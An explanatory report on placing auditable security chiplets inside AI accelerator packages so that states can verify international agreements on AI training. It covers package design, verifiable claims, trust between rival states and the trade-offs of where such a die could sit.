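# Security chiplets inside AI accelerator packages for verifying AI agreements

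## What is a security chiplet, and what would it be used to verify?

A security chiplet is a small piece of silicon that would share a sealed package with an AI processor and produce evidence about what that processor does. The processor and chiplet would come from different organisations, and rival governments could examine the chiplet's design. The evidence would be used to verify international agreements. For example, if two states agreed to limit the training of very large AI models, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but the training would happen inside chips that the other state owns and guards. Nobody has publicly described a working chiplet of this kind, though several of the technologies it would use are already in commercial products.

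A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A chiplet is a die designed to work alongside others in one package, which is the sealed assembly of dies, wiring and substrate that a factory solders to a circuit board. An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for neural network arithmetic, and most are descended from graphics processors (GPUs). The term "compute die" refers to the die or dies in the accelerator that do this arithmetic. The security die is the separately made, auditable chiplet that would verify AI agreements.

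### Inside an accelerator package

A current example is AMD's Instinct MI455X. Heise online reported in January 2026 that the bare assembly is about the size of a hand and carries 12 compute and I/O chiplets plus 12 stacks of memory. AMD (2026) announced in July that its Helios racks, which each hold 72 of these accelerators, were in production.

Eight of the twelve chiplets are compute dies. They lie on top of two larger dies that hold a shared cache, the memory controllers and the package's internal network. The other two are input/output dies, one at each end. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips other firms design, makes the compute dies on its newest 2-nanometre process and the rest on an older 3-nanometre one. Mixing processes is one of the main attractions of chiplets, and it means a small extra die from another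 production line would not be unusual in such a package.

The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies, each on a logic base die. According to AMD's 2026 white paper on the chip's architecture, the memory has a capacity of 432 gigabytes and a peak transfer rate of 23.3 terabytes per second.

Connections this dense need much finer wiring than a circuit board can provide. The standard solution is an interposer, a layer of fine wiring, often made of silicon, on which dies sit side by side. An interposer is passive if it holds only wires and active if it also holds logic. Earlier AMD accelerators used a single silicon interposer large enough to carry every die, whereas the MI455X uses small slices of silicon for the densest connections. The substrate sits underneath and connects power and signals to the board.

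A metal lid usually covers the package, spreading heat and hiding the components beneath it. When Nvidia first showed a board with its Rubin accelerators, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* identified two compute dies and eight HBM stacks per package but left open whether there were one or two I/O dies. Rubin's layout is simpler than AMD's. Nvidia connects two very large compute dies, which have 336 billion transistors in total, with a fast link inside the package and does not stack them on other logic.

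All data entering or leaving the MI455X passes through its two I/O dies, as Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* explains. At peak, the links to other accelerators carry 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), the network cards 0.6 TB/s, and the link to the host processor about 0.25 TB/s. The connection between the two base dies alone carries about 14 TB/s. Much more data can therefore move inside the package than across its boundary, which matters to anyone trying to work out from the outside what the chip is doing.

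### The claims a security die might support

A security chiplet would be one more chiplet in the accelerator package, with its own processor, its own secret keys and some connection to the other chiplets. *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists a "guarantee chiplet" as one of seven ways to add verification to accelerators. The information a security chiplet would need depends heavily on the claim it has to support.

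The most basic claim to verify is a chip's identity, because a report about one chip is worthless if it could have come from another. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip hold a private cryptographic key or a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a device-specific secret from random manufacturing variation. It rates this as highly feasible and estimates that it would take one to three years of work.

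Total computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the claim that most resembles an arms-control quota. An agreement might cap the FLOP used to train a single model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview to the same series, proposes that the hardware certify only that a model took less than some number of FLOP, without revealing the true figure or anything about the method. But no single chip trains a frontier model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia accelerators, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 over 56 days. Each security die would measure only a small part of the run, so the dies would have to exchange authenticated counts and add them up. The total would mean little unless the verifier also knew that it included every participating chip.

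That makes cluster membership, meaning which accelerators can exchange data with each other, a separate claim to verify. A rule might limit clusters to a certain size and require no inspection of the work done on clusters below that limit. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone could cheat by declaring two small clusters and then joining them with a hidden bridge device.

A state might also want to show what type of workload its chips were running, for example that they were serving existing models to users and not training new ones, or that a training run followed a method both sides consider safer. Petrie and colleagues also discuss proving that a model scored below some level on a test of dangerous capabilities. They concede that designing tests a developer cannot game remains a hard open problem, which better hardware does not solve.

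To enforce permission to run, the die would have to control the accelerator as well as report on it. The accelerator might need an unexpired licence for any job above a compute threshold. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the hardware could stop working unless its owner installed an approved firmware update about every three months. The same mechanism could provide evidence of a chip's approximate location, or prevent the chip from running in the wrong place.

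### Who distrusts whom

Commercial chip security starts from a root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour every other security check assumes. It is typically a small block of circuitry that holds keys and checks the chip's firmware at start-up. It also lets the device produce attestations, which are cryptographically authenticated statements about the device's identity, state or past activity. The device signs each statement with a private key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves which key signed the statement, but not that the circuitry holding the key works as its maker promised. Commercial users mostly trust the maker on that.

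Under a treaty, there may be no manufacturer that every party trusts. The verifying state distrusts the chip's owner, who has physical custody of the chip for years. The owner distrusts the verifying state because a device that can observe AI work could leak it, and a device that can withhold permission could be used to shut the chip down in a crisis. Either of them may distrust the designer or the foundry, since each is a company under some state's jurisdiction. The designer also has trade secrets that it does not want foreign inspectors to read.

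The main supply-side fear is a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's design or fabrication. Petrie and Aarne warn that states subject to verification may help design and make the verification hardware, and could steer it towards subtle weaknesses, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular laser attack. A Trojan could also sabotage a rival's training runs by introducing errors that are hard to notice. Such suspicions have a precedent in the long-standing speculation, noted in *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

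TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need, and only three firms make HBM. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count this concentration as an advantage, since inspectors have few factories to watch. But a state that distrusts these suppliers has almost no alternatives.

Petrie and colleagues propose using hardware in place of a neutral inspector trusted by every major power. Such an inspector would remove much of the problem, but they think one would be extremely difficult to find or create. Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. Even a perfect security die would help mainly with the first task, and it could not provide information about accelerators that lack one. Large gaps remain in what is known about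 who owns existing chips and where they are. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted, it could trace 15.7 million to an owning company, and it had located the facilities that house only 15%.

### Covert and overt violators

How strong the die must be depends on whether the violator is covert or overt. A covert violator cheats only if it expects to escape detection, and the need for secrecy limits how many people it can involve and how many chips it can tamper with. Petrie and Aarne use Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as a benchmark for how large a secret operation a company can run, and think a state might manage one with hundreds of specialists. An overt violator breaks the agreement openly, so it can assign thousands of engineers to defeating the hardware and repeat any method they find across the whole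 fleet.

Verification produces evidence about whether a party is complying with an agreement. It deters covert violators because they expect to be caught. It does little against a party that violates the agreement openly, since the violation is already known. Stopping that party requires enforcement, in which the hardware itself prevents the forbidden use. An enforcement mechanism has to withstand attacks by an owner who has no fear of discovery.

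The two kinds of tamper protection correspond to this distinction. Tamper-evident hardware leaves signs of interference that an inspector can find later. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts to interference by erasing its keys or disabling the device. Petrie and colleagues sketch a design in which breaking into the enclosure would erase the key that signs the chip's claims, and could optionally blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. They would keep this circuit entirely separate from the processor that does the checking, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This would address the owner's fear of a remote off-switch, provided the owner believes the circuit is separate.

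The number of chips an attacker must defeat also depends on the purpose. One compromised accelerator may be enough to steal a model's weights (the numbers that a trained model consists of), while escaping a licensing rule at a useful scale could mean modifying thousands or millions. A defence that takes an attacker a week per chip to defeat is therefore far too weak to protect weights, but it may be excellent for enforcing licences. Petrie and Aarne ask only that cheating cost more than it gains for most actors in most circumstances. That seems the right standard, but the gain is hard to estimate, and a government convinced that the leader in AI will dominate the century would pay a great deal to cheat.

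### Two tests

The die is auditable only if rival states can obtain its complete design, satisfy themselves that it hides nothing, and confirm that the manufactured dies match the design.

If the accelerator's owner can remove, replace or disconnect the security chiplet and still do useful AI work, an overt violator will do so, and a covert violator only needs to hide having done so.

Passing one of these tests is much easier than passing both. Verification hardware in its own package, attached to the accelerator's board or server, can be fully open to inspection, but the owner may be able to separate it from the chip it monitors. Verification logic built into the compute die is very hard to remove, but it is part of a proprietary design that the manufacturer doesn't want to publish, and Petrie and Aarne warn that such deep integration would make outside audits challenging. Proponents of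 a security die hope that a separate piece of silicon in the same package can pass both tests.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Chipmakers routinely sell packages that combine many dies from different production lines, and the basic security functions are also common in commercial products. According to AMD's white paper, the MI455X has a silicon root of trust, supports a standard protocol that components use to authenticate one another, and offers a protected mode for confidential workloads and optional encryption on the links between accelerators.

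Some commercial designs also put one chiplet in charge of security. AMD (2024) describes in a white paper a central "anchor" die that serves as root of trust for the whole package, while other chiplets, including some from outside vendors, can handle their own secure start-up, identification and attestation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* describes an architecture built around a "Main Security Chiplet". Secure-IC sells chiplet designers a ready-made security block (*Integrated Secure Element for Chiplet*) that can encrypt traffic over UCIe, an open standard for links between dies. These products and designs are meant for commercial customers who trust their suppliers. A chiplet used to verify a treaty would have to convince a foreign government that trusts neither the supplier nor the customer. Aarne and Petrie expect most commercial designs to fall short of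 that, because their makers work to less demanding threat models and hurry to market.

The verification functions are still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip FLOP counting, attestation strong enough for governance, and hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that still need research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that on-chip methods in general give the best view of what a chip is doing, but lists unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers as drawbacks. It adds that states may have to replace accelerators whose built-in security is too weak.

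## Why place verification hardware inside the package?

The security chiplet grew out of a broader proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Its designers first wanted a separate chip next to the accelerator, with an enclosure around both. Over the following year, they also considered putting the verification hardware on the compute die, on the network card and under the memory. Each position makes some kinds of cheating harder and others easier.

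### From a sealed board to a chiplet

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, interim report, August 2024) proposed sealing each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-responsive enclosure with a second chip, the "secure processor". This processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, check the accelerator's work against agreed rules and block whatever broke them. Its design would be open source, and a set number of the parties to an agreement would have to sign any change to its firmware, so no single government could rewrite the rules.

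The team considered four other arrangements, none of which used a chiplet. The first was to rewrite the firmware of existing accelerators. The second was to build the secure processor into the accelerator chip, either as a distinct block or disguised among the other circuits. The third was to attach a device that monitors power use and other coarse signals. The fourth was to put the checks on network switches or on the ordinary processors that manage a group of accelerators.

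The reasons Petrie and colleagues gave for putting the secure processor on its own chip are still the main argument for a security die. Outsiders who saw little of the design process or the supply chain would find a separate chip easier to audit and trust than a block inside a closed design. The accelerator's designers would have less to change, and the same chip could serve several kinds of accelerator. Petrie and colleagues conceded one major drawback: someone could intercept accelerators in the supply chain and use them without restrictions, unless each accelerator were built not to work without its own secure processor. They left open whether one chip or two would be better.

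In the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), backers of the idea predicted that a concerted research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The FlexHEG authors describe building more modest hardware, none of it a chiplet. A proof of concept under way in 2024 used off-the-shelf parts, cost less than $5,000 per unit and did not aim to meet every security requirement. By April 2025 there was a prototype that measured power use in detail.

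The idea of a chiplet appeared that April in the technical report by Petrie and Aarne, who renamed the secure processor the "Guarantee Processor" and suggested that future accelerators could include it as a standalone chiplet or as part of another die. But they also wanted hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, which favoured parts that a third party could make and fit. They therefore identified the network interface controller (NIC), which connects accelerators to the wider data-centre network, as a promising place to start.

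Two months later, Petrie devoted a separate proposal, *Guaranteeable Memory*, to the chiplet. It describes an open-source guarantee chiplet underneath the HBM stacks, where it would observe memory traffic directly. Several leading accelerators use the same HBM standard, so one design might fit them all. Petrie expects the chiplet's position to make tampering difficult, and he wants its guarantees to hold even if the compute die can't be trusted. That would be a large advantage over any on-die block, but it is still an untested design goal.

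### The case for a discrete module

The parties can agree on who makes a discrete module, and they can add it to existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne describe several places for one in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. Each tray has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and a verification device could use one of these slots. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's HBM directly. The NIC is also replaceable, and Amazon has fitted its own in these racks.

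A memory read from a drive slot passes through several components on its way to the memory, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify the result. Nvidia's protected mode for confidential workloads also blocked such reads when Petrie and Aarne were writing. A NIC has better access because traffic between servers must pass through it, but it can't monitor most activity inside a server unless it also reads the memory from outside.

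The owner could also disconnect the module. In the FlexHEG design, the enclosure is meant to prevent this, but its size involves trade-offs. A large enclosure around many accelerators is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit any of them closely. But accelerators break down often. Meta's largest Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians would have to keep opening the enclosure without weakening it, and an attacker who got through it once could reach every accelerator inside.

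Smaller enclosures avoid these problems but leave more wiring exposed, and the accelerators would have to encrypt the data that crosses it. Petrie and colleagues roughly estimated how much computation this would take on Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022. Its fast links carry 900 gigabytes per second, and encryption takes about 60 operations per byte, or 54 trillion operations per second. That is around 3% of the chip's peak of 1,980 trillion. Dedicated encryption circuits would take this work off the AI hardware but would take up space.

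The package is about the smallest boundary that can contain a separate chiplet. When an accelerator fails, the data centre can replace the whole package without opening it. An attacker has to repeat the attack on each package.

### The case for an on-die block

A foundry prints circuits onto a wafer using masks, which are master patterns for each layer. If the verification logic is on the same masks as the AI circuits, every compute die leaves the foundry with it, so no one can divert dies before it is added. Petrie and Aarne add that signals that stay on the die are much harder for an attacker to modify.

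Some of the necessary hardware is already inside the package. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors on each of its GPUs to handle management and security, and some of them run a subsystem with access to the entire chip, including the memory controllers. With the manufacturer's help, a firmware update might turn these processors into crude verification devices without new silicon.

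A rival state would have little reason to believe the results, because the processors are part of a proprietary chip and an auditor would struggle to show that their firmware does what the manufacturer promises. Petrie and Aarne suggest a compromise in which the verification logic has its own block and the manufacturer publishes only that part of the design. This helps, but an auditor would still know nothing about the circuits that send data to the block, or whether the rest of the die can bypass it.

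### Why some experts distrust on-chip security

Mauricio Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think on-chip verification has an inherent conflict because the same chip has to run the AI work and verify it. Strengthening security may require delaying or replacing the whole accelerator or changing its supply chain, and the manufacturer has commercial reasons to refuse. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will contain flaws that owners can exploit and nobody can repair after manufacture.

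Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. On-chip FLOP counting and licensing are still research problems, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Baker and colleagues see separate monitoring devices as a way around the worst of this, because the makers of these devices can put security first and both sides can vet the result. They acknowledge that a device outside the chip has to infer what the chip is doing, so its estimates have wider margins of error. They also note that precise monitoring might take one device per accelerator, which means millions of devices, and that capturing all the traffic between accelerators would mean redesigning communication hardware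 that is proprietary or shares a package with the AI chips. The most ambitious form of external monitoring could therefore require changes inside the package.

A security die falls between Baker and colleagues' categories. It would be a separate device with its own designers, who could give up speed for security without slowing the compute die. But nobody could add it to existing accelerators, and it would need cooperation from the manufacturers whose incentives worry Baker and colleagues.

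A dedicated security chip does not guarantee good security. One expert said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained. These modules are hardware reserved for security functions such as storing keys. In 2020, researchers broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. Experts still often said that dedicated security hardware would be an improvement on the broader-purpose processors in Nvidia's chips. A separate die would probably be harder to break than a shared one, but a state with thousands of samples to practise on might well succeed.

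### Watching the data centre's boundary

Another approach needs no trusted chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring every cable that connects an AI data centre to the outside world. It builds on the "digital perimeter", which Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative introduced in 2025 and which also keeps a commitment to a cluster's traffic.

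All traffic would pass through a gateway device. The gateway computes hashes of the data (short fingerprints that change if the data changes) and sends only these to the verifying state, while the owner keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared computation and checks that the results agree. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is.

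Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The gateway also overwrites parts of each packet's header that could conceal a message. The replacement values have to be random, and neither side should control them, so each side commits to a secret number before the two are revealed and combined. The gateway then releases packets on a fixed schedule, since their timing could also carry a message.

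Cankaya and colleagues chose this design partly because they doubt that rival states can establish joint trust in any processor. They cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single method of checking chip design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. One attack in the survey is swapping a die inside a package, which directly threatens a security die.

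The boundary can also leak data. AI models do not always produce exactly the same output when rerun, so the checks have to tolerate small differences, and an owner could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits per token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the outputs exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage, and the researchers cite recent progress toward doing so.

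The proposal still needs a hardware demonstration. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. But the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months, far less than a new accelerator package.

The gateway would also do a narrower job than a security die. It is meant to stop an owner from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it does not directly prevent the work. It depends on physical monitoring to rule out other connections, such as a hidden radio link. It cannot enforce a licence on an individual accelerator, and it provides no information about accelerators elsewhere, whereas a security die would travel with its chip. The gateway looks like the easier first step for known data centres that serve AI models to customers and that both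 sides can watch. The case for a security die is stronger when chips might move, or when an agreement has to hold even if one side decides to break it openly.

### Both strengths or both weaknesses?

The hope is that a security die would combine the advantages of a discrete module and an on-die block. It could have an open design and its own manufacturer, so auditors would not need the accelerator designer's secrets. It would also sit under the package lid, close to the data, where an attacker would struggle to reach it without risking damage to an expensive accelerator. If the compute die would not run without the security die, a cheater would gain very little by stealing accelerators before assembly.

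A security chiplet inside the package might combine the weaknesses of a separate device and a block on the compute die. It is still a separate part, so someone could leave it out, replace it with a lookalike or cut its connections. Once the factory has sealed the package, an inspector can't see the chiplet any more easily than a block on the compute die. Like that block, it depends on the accelerator manufacturer, and much of its information might come from a compute die that no outsider can audit.

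The published proposals do not settle which hypothesis is right, and the answer may differ between designs. An owner would find it much harder to run the accelerator without a die that carries all its memory traffic than without one at the edge of the package that has a single link to the compute die.

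## Where in the package could the security die sit?

A security die could sit beside the compute die, inside the wiring layer beneath it, or under the memory, or it could be bonded directly to the compute die. The position determines how much data can reach the security die and which company would have to attach it.

### Microbumps and hybrid bonds

A die connects to the layer above or below it through a grid of metal contacts. The pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring contacts. Halving the pitch fits four times as many contacts into the same area.

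Many of the connections inside accelerator packages are microbumps, tiny beads of solder that the packaging company melts to join two surfaces. One of Intel's current server processors has a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps) of 45 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), according to Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*. Intel has validated a pitch of about 36 µm and is testing 25 µm. Below that, each bump holds so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely.

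Hybrid bonding needs no solder. The foundry polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, presses them together so the insulating material sticks, and heats them so the copper pads fuse. TSMC sells this as part of its SoIC stacking technology, and Intel's version is Foveros Direct. SoIC's pitch is 6 µm today and should reach 4.5 µm in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*. A cheaper kind of SoIC uses microbumps. TSMC's 2024 roadmap projected its pitch at 25 µm in 2025 and 16 µm in 2027, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress*.

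The open UCIe standard has a version for stacked dies, UCIe-3D. *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, by the UCIe Consortium's chair, Das Sharma, gives its pitch (the spacing between contacts) as 9 µm down to about 1 µm. The consortium's *Specifications* page puts the upper end higher, at 10 to 25 µm. Both dies must have the same pitch because their contacts touch directly, so a security die made for one accelerator might not bond to another, even if both accelerators follow the standard.

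### How much a small die could carry

Suppose the security die measures 2 mm by 2 mm and has contacts in a square grid across one face. The number of contacts is the area divided by the square of the pitch, so a 45 µm pitch gives just under 2,000.

The traffic that the contacts can carry is harder to work out because some of them have to supply power. Das Sharma gives a bandwidth density of 1.35 TB/s per square millimetre for side-by-side dies at a 25 µm pitch, and 300 TB/s per square millimetre for stacked dies at 1 µm. Each hybrid bond between stacked dies runs at most at an eighth of the speed of a side-by-side connection, but there are far more of them. The figures below for 9 and 6 µm assume that traffic rises in proportion to the number of contacts.

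| Type of contact | Pitch | Contacts on 4 mm² | Peak traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbump | 25 µm | 6,400 | 5.4 TB/s |
| Hybrid bond | 9 µm | 49,000 | 15 TB/s |
| Hybrid bond | 6 µm | 111,000 | 33 TB/s |
| Hybrid bond | 1 µm | 4 million | 1,200 TB/s |

The memory in AMD's MI455X transfers at most 23.3 TB/s in total. At TSMC's current hybrid-bonding pitch, a security die the size of a lentil could in principle receive a copy of all that traffic. With microbumps, the same die could keep up with only about two of the twelve memory stacks. Even that estimate is generous, because links between side-by-side dies use only the contacts near the edge. If the traffic had to pass through the security die, each byte would need to enter and leave, which would halve the traffic it could handle in either case.

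Processing the data would be much harder than receiving it. At the FlexHEG team's estimate of 60 operations per byte, encrypting all of it would take 1,400 trillion operations per second, or about 70% of an H100's peak. Dedicated circuits would be far more efficient, but a die this small would probably still have to count transfers or examine samples rather than process all the data.

Some tasks need very little bandwidth. UCIe allows a separate management link that uses four bumps and carries 800 megabits per second in each direction. That is plenty for licences, signatures and counter readings, though the readings are useful only if the verifier has some reason to trust the counters.

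### Beside the compute die

Placing the security die next to the compute die on a passive interposer would change the usual assembly process least. TSMC's version of this process is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, attaches the compute dies and finished memory stacks with microbumps, and fills the gaps around the bumps. It then cuts the wafer and mounts each assembly on a substrate. An independent manufacturer could supply the security die, and TSMC would attach it to the interposer along with the other components. Intel's EMIB process uses small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of a full interposer, but the manufacturer could supply the security die in much the same way.

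Adding a security die should not ruin many more packages. TSMC reported yields above 98% for CoWoS packages with interposers 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). If such a package holds a total of 20 dies and memory stacks, and faulty placement causes all the losses, each placement succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Placing the security die would then ruin about one more package in a thousand.

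The security die must work, since a faulty one could waste a whole package of expensive silicon. Manufacturers normally test dies while they are still on the wafer, by touching their contacts with fine probes. Das Sharma notes that this works for ordinary bumps but not for microbumps, so the security die would need some larger contacts just for testing.

Heat is a minor problem because the security die would have its own path to the lid. Space is a bigger problem. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that memory stacks take up two edges of a typical compute die, and the other two carry connections that leave the package. A security die that needed only the management link could sit away from these edges, because UCIe 3.0 lets that link run for up to 100 mm.

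A die in the corner of the package could monitor little of its traffic, though, because it would receive only what the other dies sent it. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) point out in a footnote to *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* that a security chiplet on a passive interposer would have to be the central junction for the package's traffic, which might limit bandwidth. A die in the corner might also depend on the other dies for power. AMD offers several ways to include other companies' chiplets in its packages, but its own anchor die manages the power supply for all of them.

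### Inside the interposer

If the security circuits were part of an active interposer, traffic between dies would have to cross them. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, review several such designs, most of them their own. Interposers can use old 65 or 90 nanometre processes, so a government could realistically commission them from a domestic factory it trusts. A packaging company would then attach the other dies. The interposer's designer would need to know the position of every microbump on every die.

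In one of these designs, with 64 simple processor cores, logic takes up 2.68% of the interposer, so few manufacturing defects would land on a working circuit. Moving the communication network and voltage regulators from the chiplets into the interposer reduced total silicon area by 18.5% and power use by 3.2%, even with the security monitors included. These results, which come from design software and simulations, suggest that the monitors can require little silicon area and power, at least in a small system.

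An AI accelerator is a much harder case. The nearest equivalent in the MI455X is the pair of 3-nanometre base dies under its compute dies. If a trusted factory made these with 65-nanometre equipment, they would have to move tens of terabytes per second through much larger and slower circuits. If AMD kept its base dies and the security interposer sat beneath them, much of the traffic would never reach the interposer.

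The largest packages are also moving away from single silicon interposers. A silicon bridge containing logic would be a smaller version of the same idea and could carry the traffic between a compute die and its memory. Ahmad and colleagues report that Intel plans such active bridges and that TSMC is further along with its own. Intel's current test bridge, which contains no logic, measures 3 mm by 18 mm, so there would be room for security circuits. But a package needs several bridges, and an inspector would have to trust or check each one. Heat from the circuits would also have to escape through the hot dies on top, which favours simple monitors over powerful processors.

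### Under the memory

All data moving to or from HBM passes through the base die, so Petrie's Guaranteeable Memory proposal puts a guarantee chiplet under the stack. The security circuits could be part of the base die or on their own die underneath it.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron build the stacks. They etch vertical holes through each memory die and fill them with metal, thin the wafers, and add bumps to both sides. Then they stack the dies on the base die and bond them with heat, pressure or both. The vertical connections have a pitch of about 40 µm. The manufacturer sends the finished stack to the company that assembles the accelerator package.

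HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 data connections per stack. At 8 gigabits per second each, they carry about 2 TB/s, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*. The next version, HBM4E, should reach 3 TB/s. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*, citing figures from the chip design company GUC, reports that the circuits an accelerator needs to communicate with one HBM4E stack occupy 15 square millimetres and use 9 watts. A separate security die that received this traffic and passed it on would need at least one interface of similar capacity, and probably two, so it would be several times larger than the 4-square-millimetre die in the example above.

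An extra layer would also reduce yield because, as Patel and colleagues explain, losses multiply with every bond. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 89% of stacks with twelve bonds will work, and a thirteenth bond reduces this to 88%. Height is also limited because memory stacks have to be level with the compute die beside them. The industry has already raised the limit from 720 to 775 µm, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. Making room for a security die might require using thinner memory dies, which break more easily, or removing one.

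Manufacturers will be wary of adding heat here. DRAM, the type of memory in these stacks, tolerates heat poorly, and Patel and colleagues say that HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres. Much of the heat from a base die has to rise through the memory above it. Putting the security circuits inside the base die would avoid the extra bond and height, but the circuits would still add heat. Rival states would also have to audit the whole base die.

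### Who makes the base die?

Until recently, memory companies mostly made base dies with the same processes as the memory above them. With HBM4, most have switched to the kind of process that foundries use for processors, which leaves more room for functions such as monitoring. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process. It also reports that SK hynix uses a 12-nanometre process from TSMC and plans to move to 3 nanometres for HBM4E.

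They also let accelerator companies specify what goes into the base die. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the area of Nvidia's Rubin compute dies is used to communicate with HBM. Moving much of this circuitry into the base die would free space for AI arithmetic. Marvell, which designs custom chips, has published plans for a base die with its own memory controller, monitoring functions and custom logic.

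Nvidia's custom HBM, called NVHBM, moves the memory controller from the GPU into the base die. In *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, Park (2026) writes that Nvidia has reportedly asked all three memory companies to have TSMC make these base dies on its 3-nanometre process. Samsung, which has its own foundry, will reportedly comply, according to Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026). Micron has confirmed that TSMC will make its next base die. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* that SK hynix is reportedly considering Intel as well as TSMC.

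This weakens the case for putting a security die under the memory, which appealed partly because one open design might fit several accelerators. Park quotes Kim Joung-ho, a professor at the Korean research university KAIST, who says that designing memory is a different job with each of Nvidia, AMD and Google. The memory companies' independence would also matter less if Nvidia designed the controller in the base die and TSMC manufactured it. Another KAIST researcher told Park that memory companies still lead most of the design work, but that they could end up making little more than the memory dies if their customers take over most of the base die.

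UCIe 4.0 could bring back a standard connection in another form. It defines a link between processors and the logic dies that serve memory, and an open security die could use that link. But the largest accelerator companies would have to adopt the standard, and custom memory gives them an incentive to keep their own interfaces.

### Bonded to the compute die

A security die bonded to the compute die could reach signals that never leave the compute die. *Introspective 3D Chips* (Mysore, Agrawal and colleagues, 2006) proposed stacking an analysis layer on ordinary processors to help programmers find bugs. Every processor would have connection points for this layer, but only developers would pay for the layer. The paper calculates that the unused connection points would add no more than 0.021 square millimetres to the chip's area and 0.9% to its power consumption.

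*Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration* (Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues, 2010) proposed using this for security. A "control plane" stacked on top of a commercial processor could copy, reroute, replace or block signals by operating small switching transistors that the processor's designers had placed along selected wires. The paper compared this with a separate security chip on the circuit board, which could exchange up to 8 bytes at a time at about 400 megahertz, with a delay of more than 200 processor cycles. The stacked layer could exchange up to 128 bytes at a time at more than 2 gigahertz, or about 80 times as much data per second.

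For example, the team designed a monitor that stops one program from inferring another's encryption key through their shared cache. The monitor did not slow down the cache in their tests. They tested the switching circuits in simulation and the monitor as a separate design, but never built the stacked chip.

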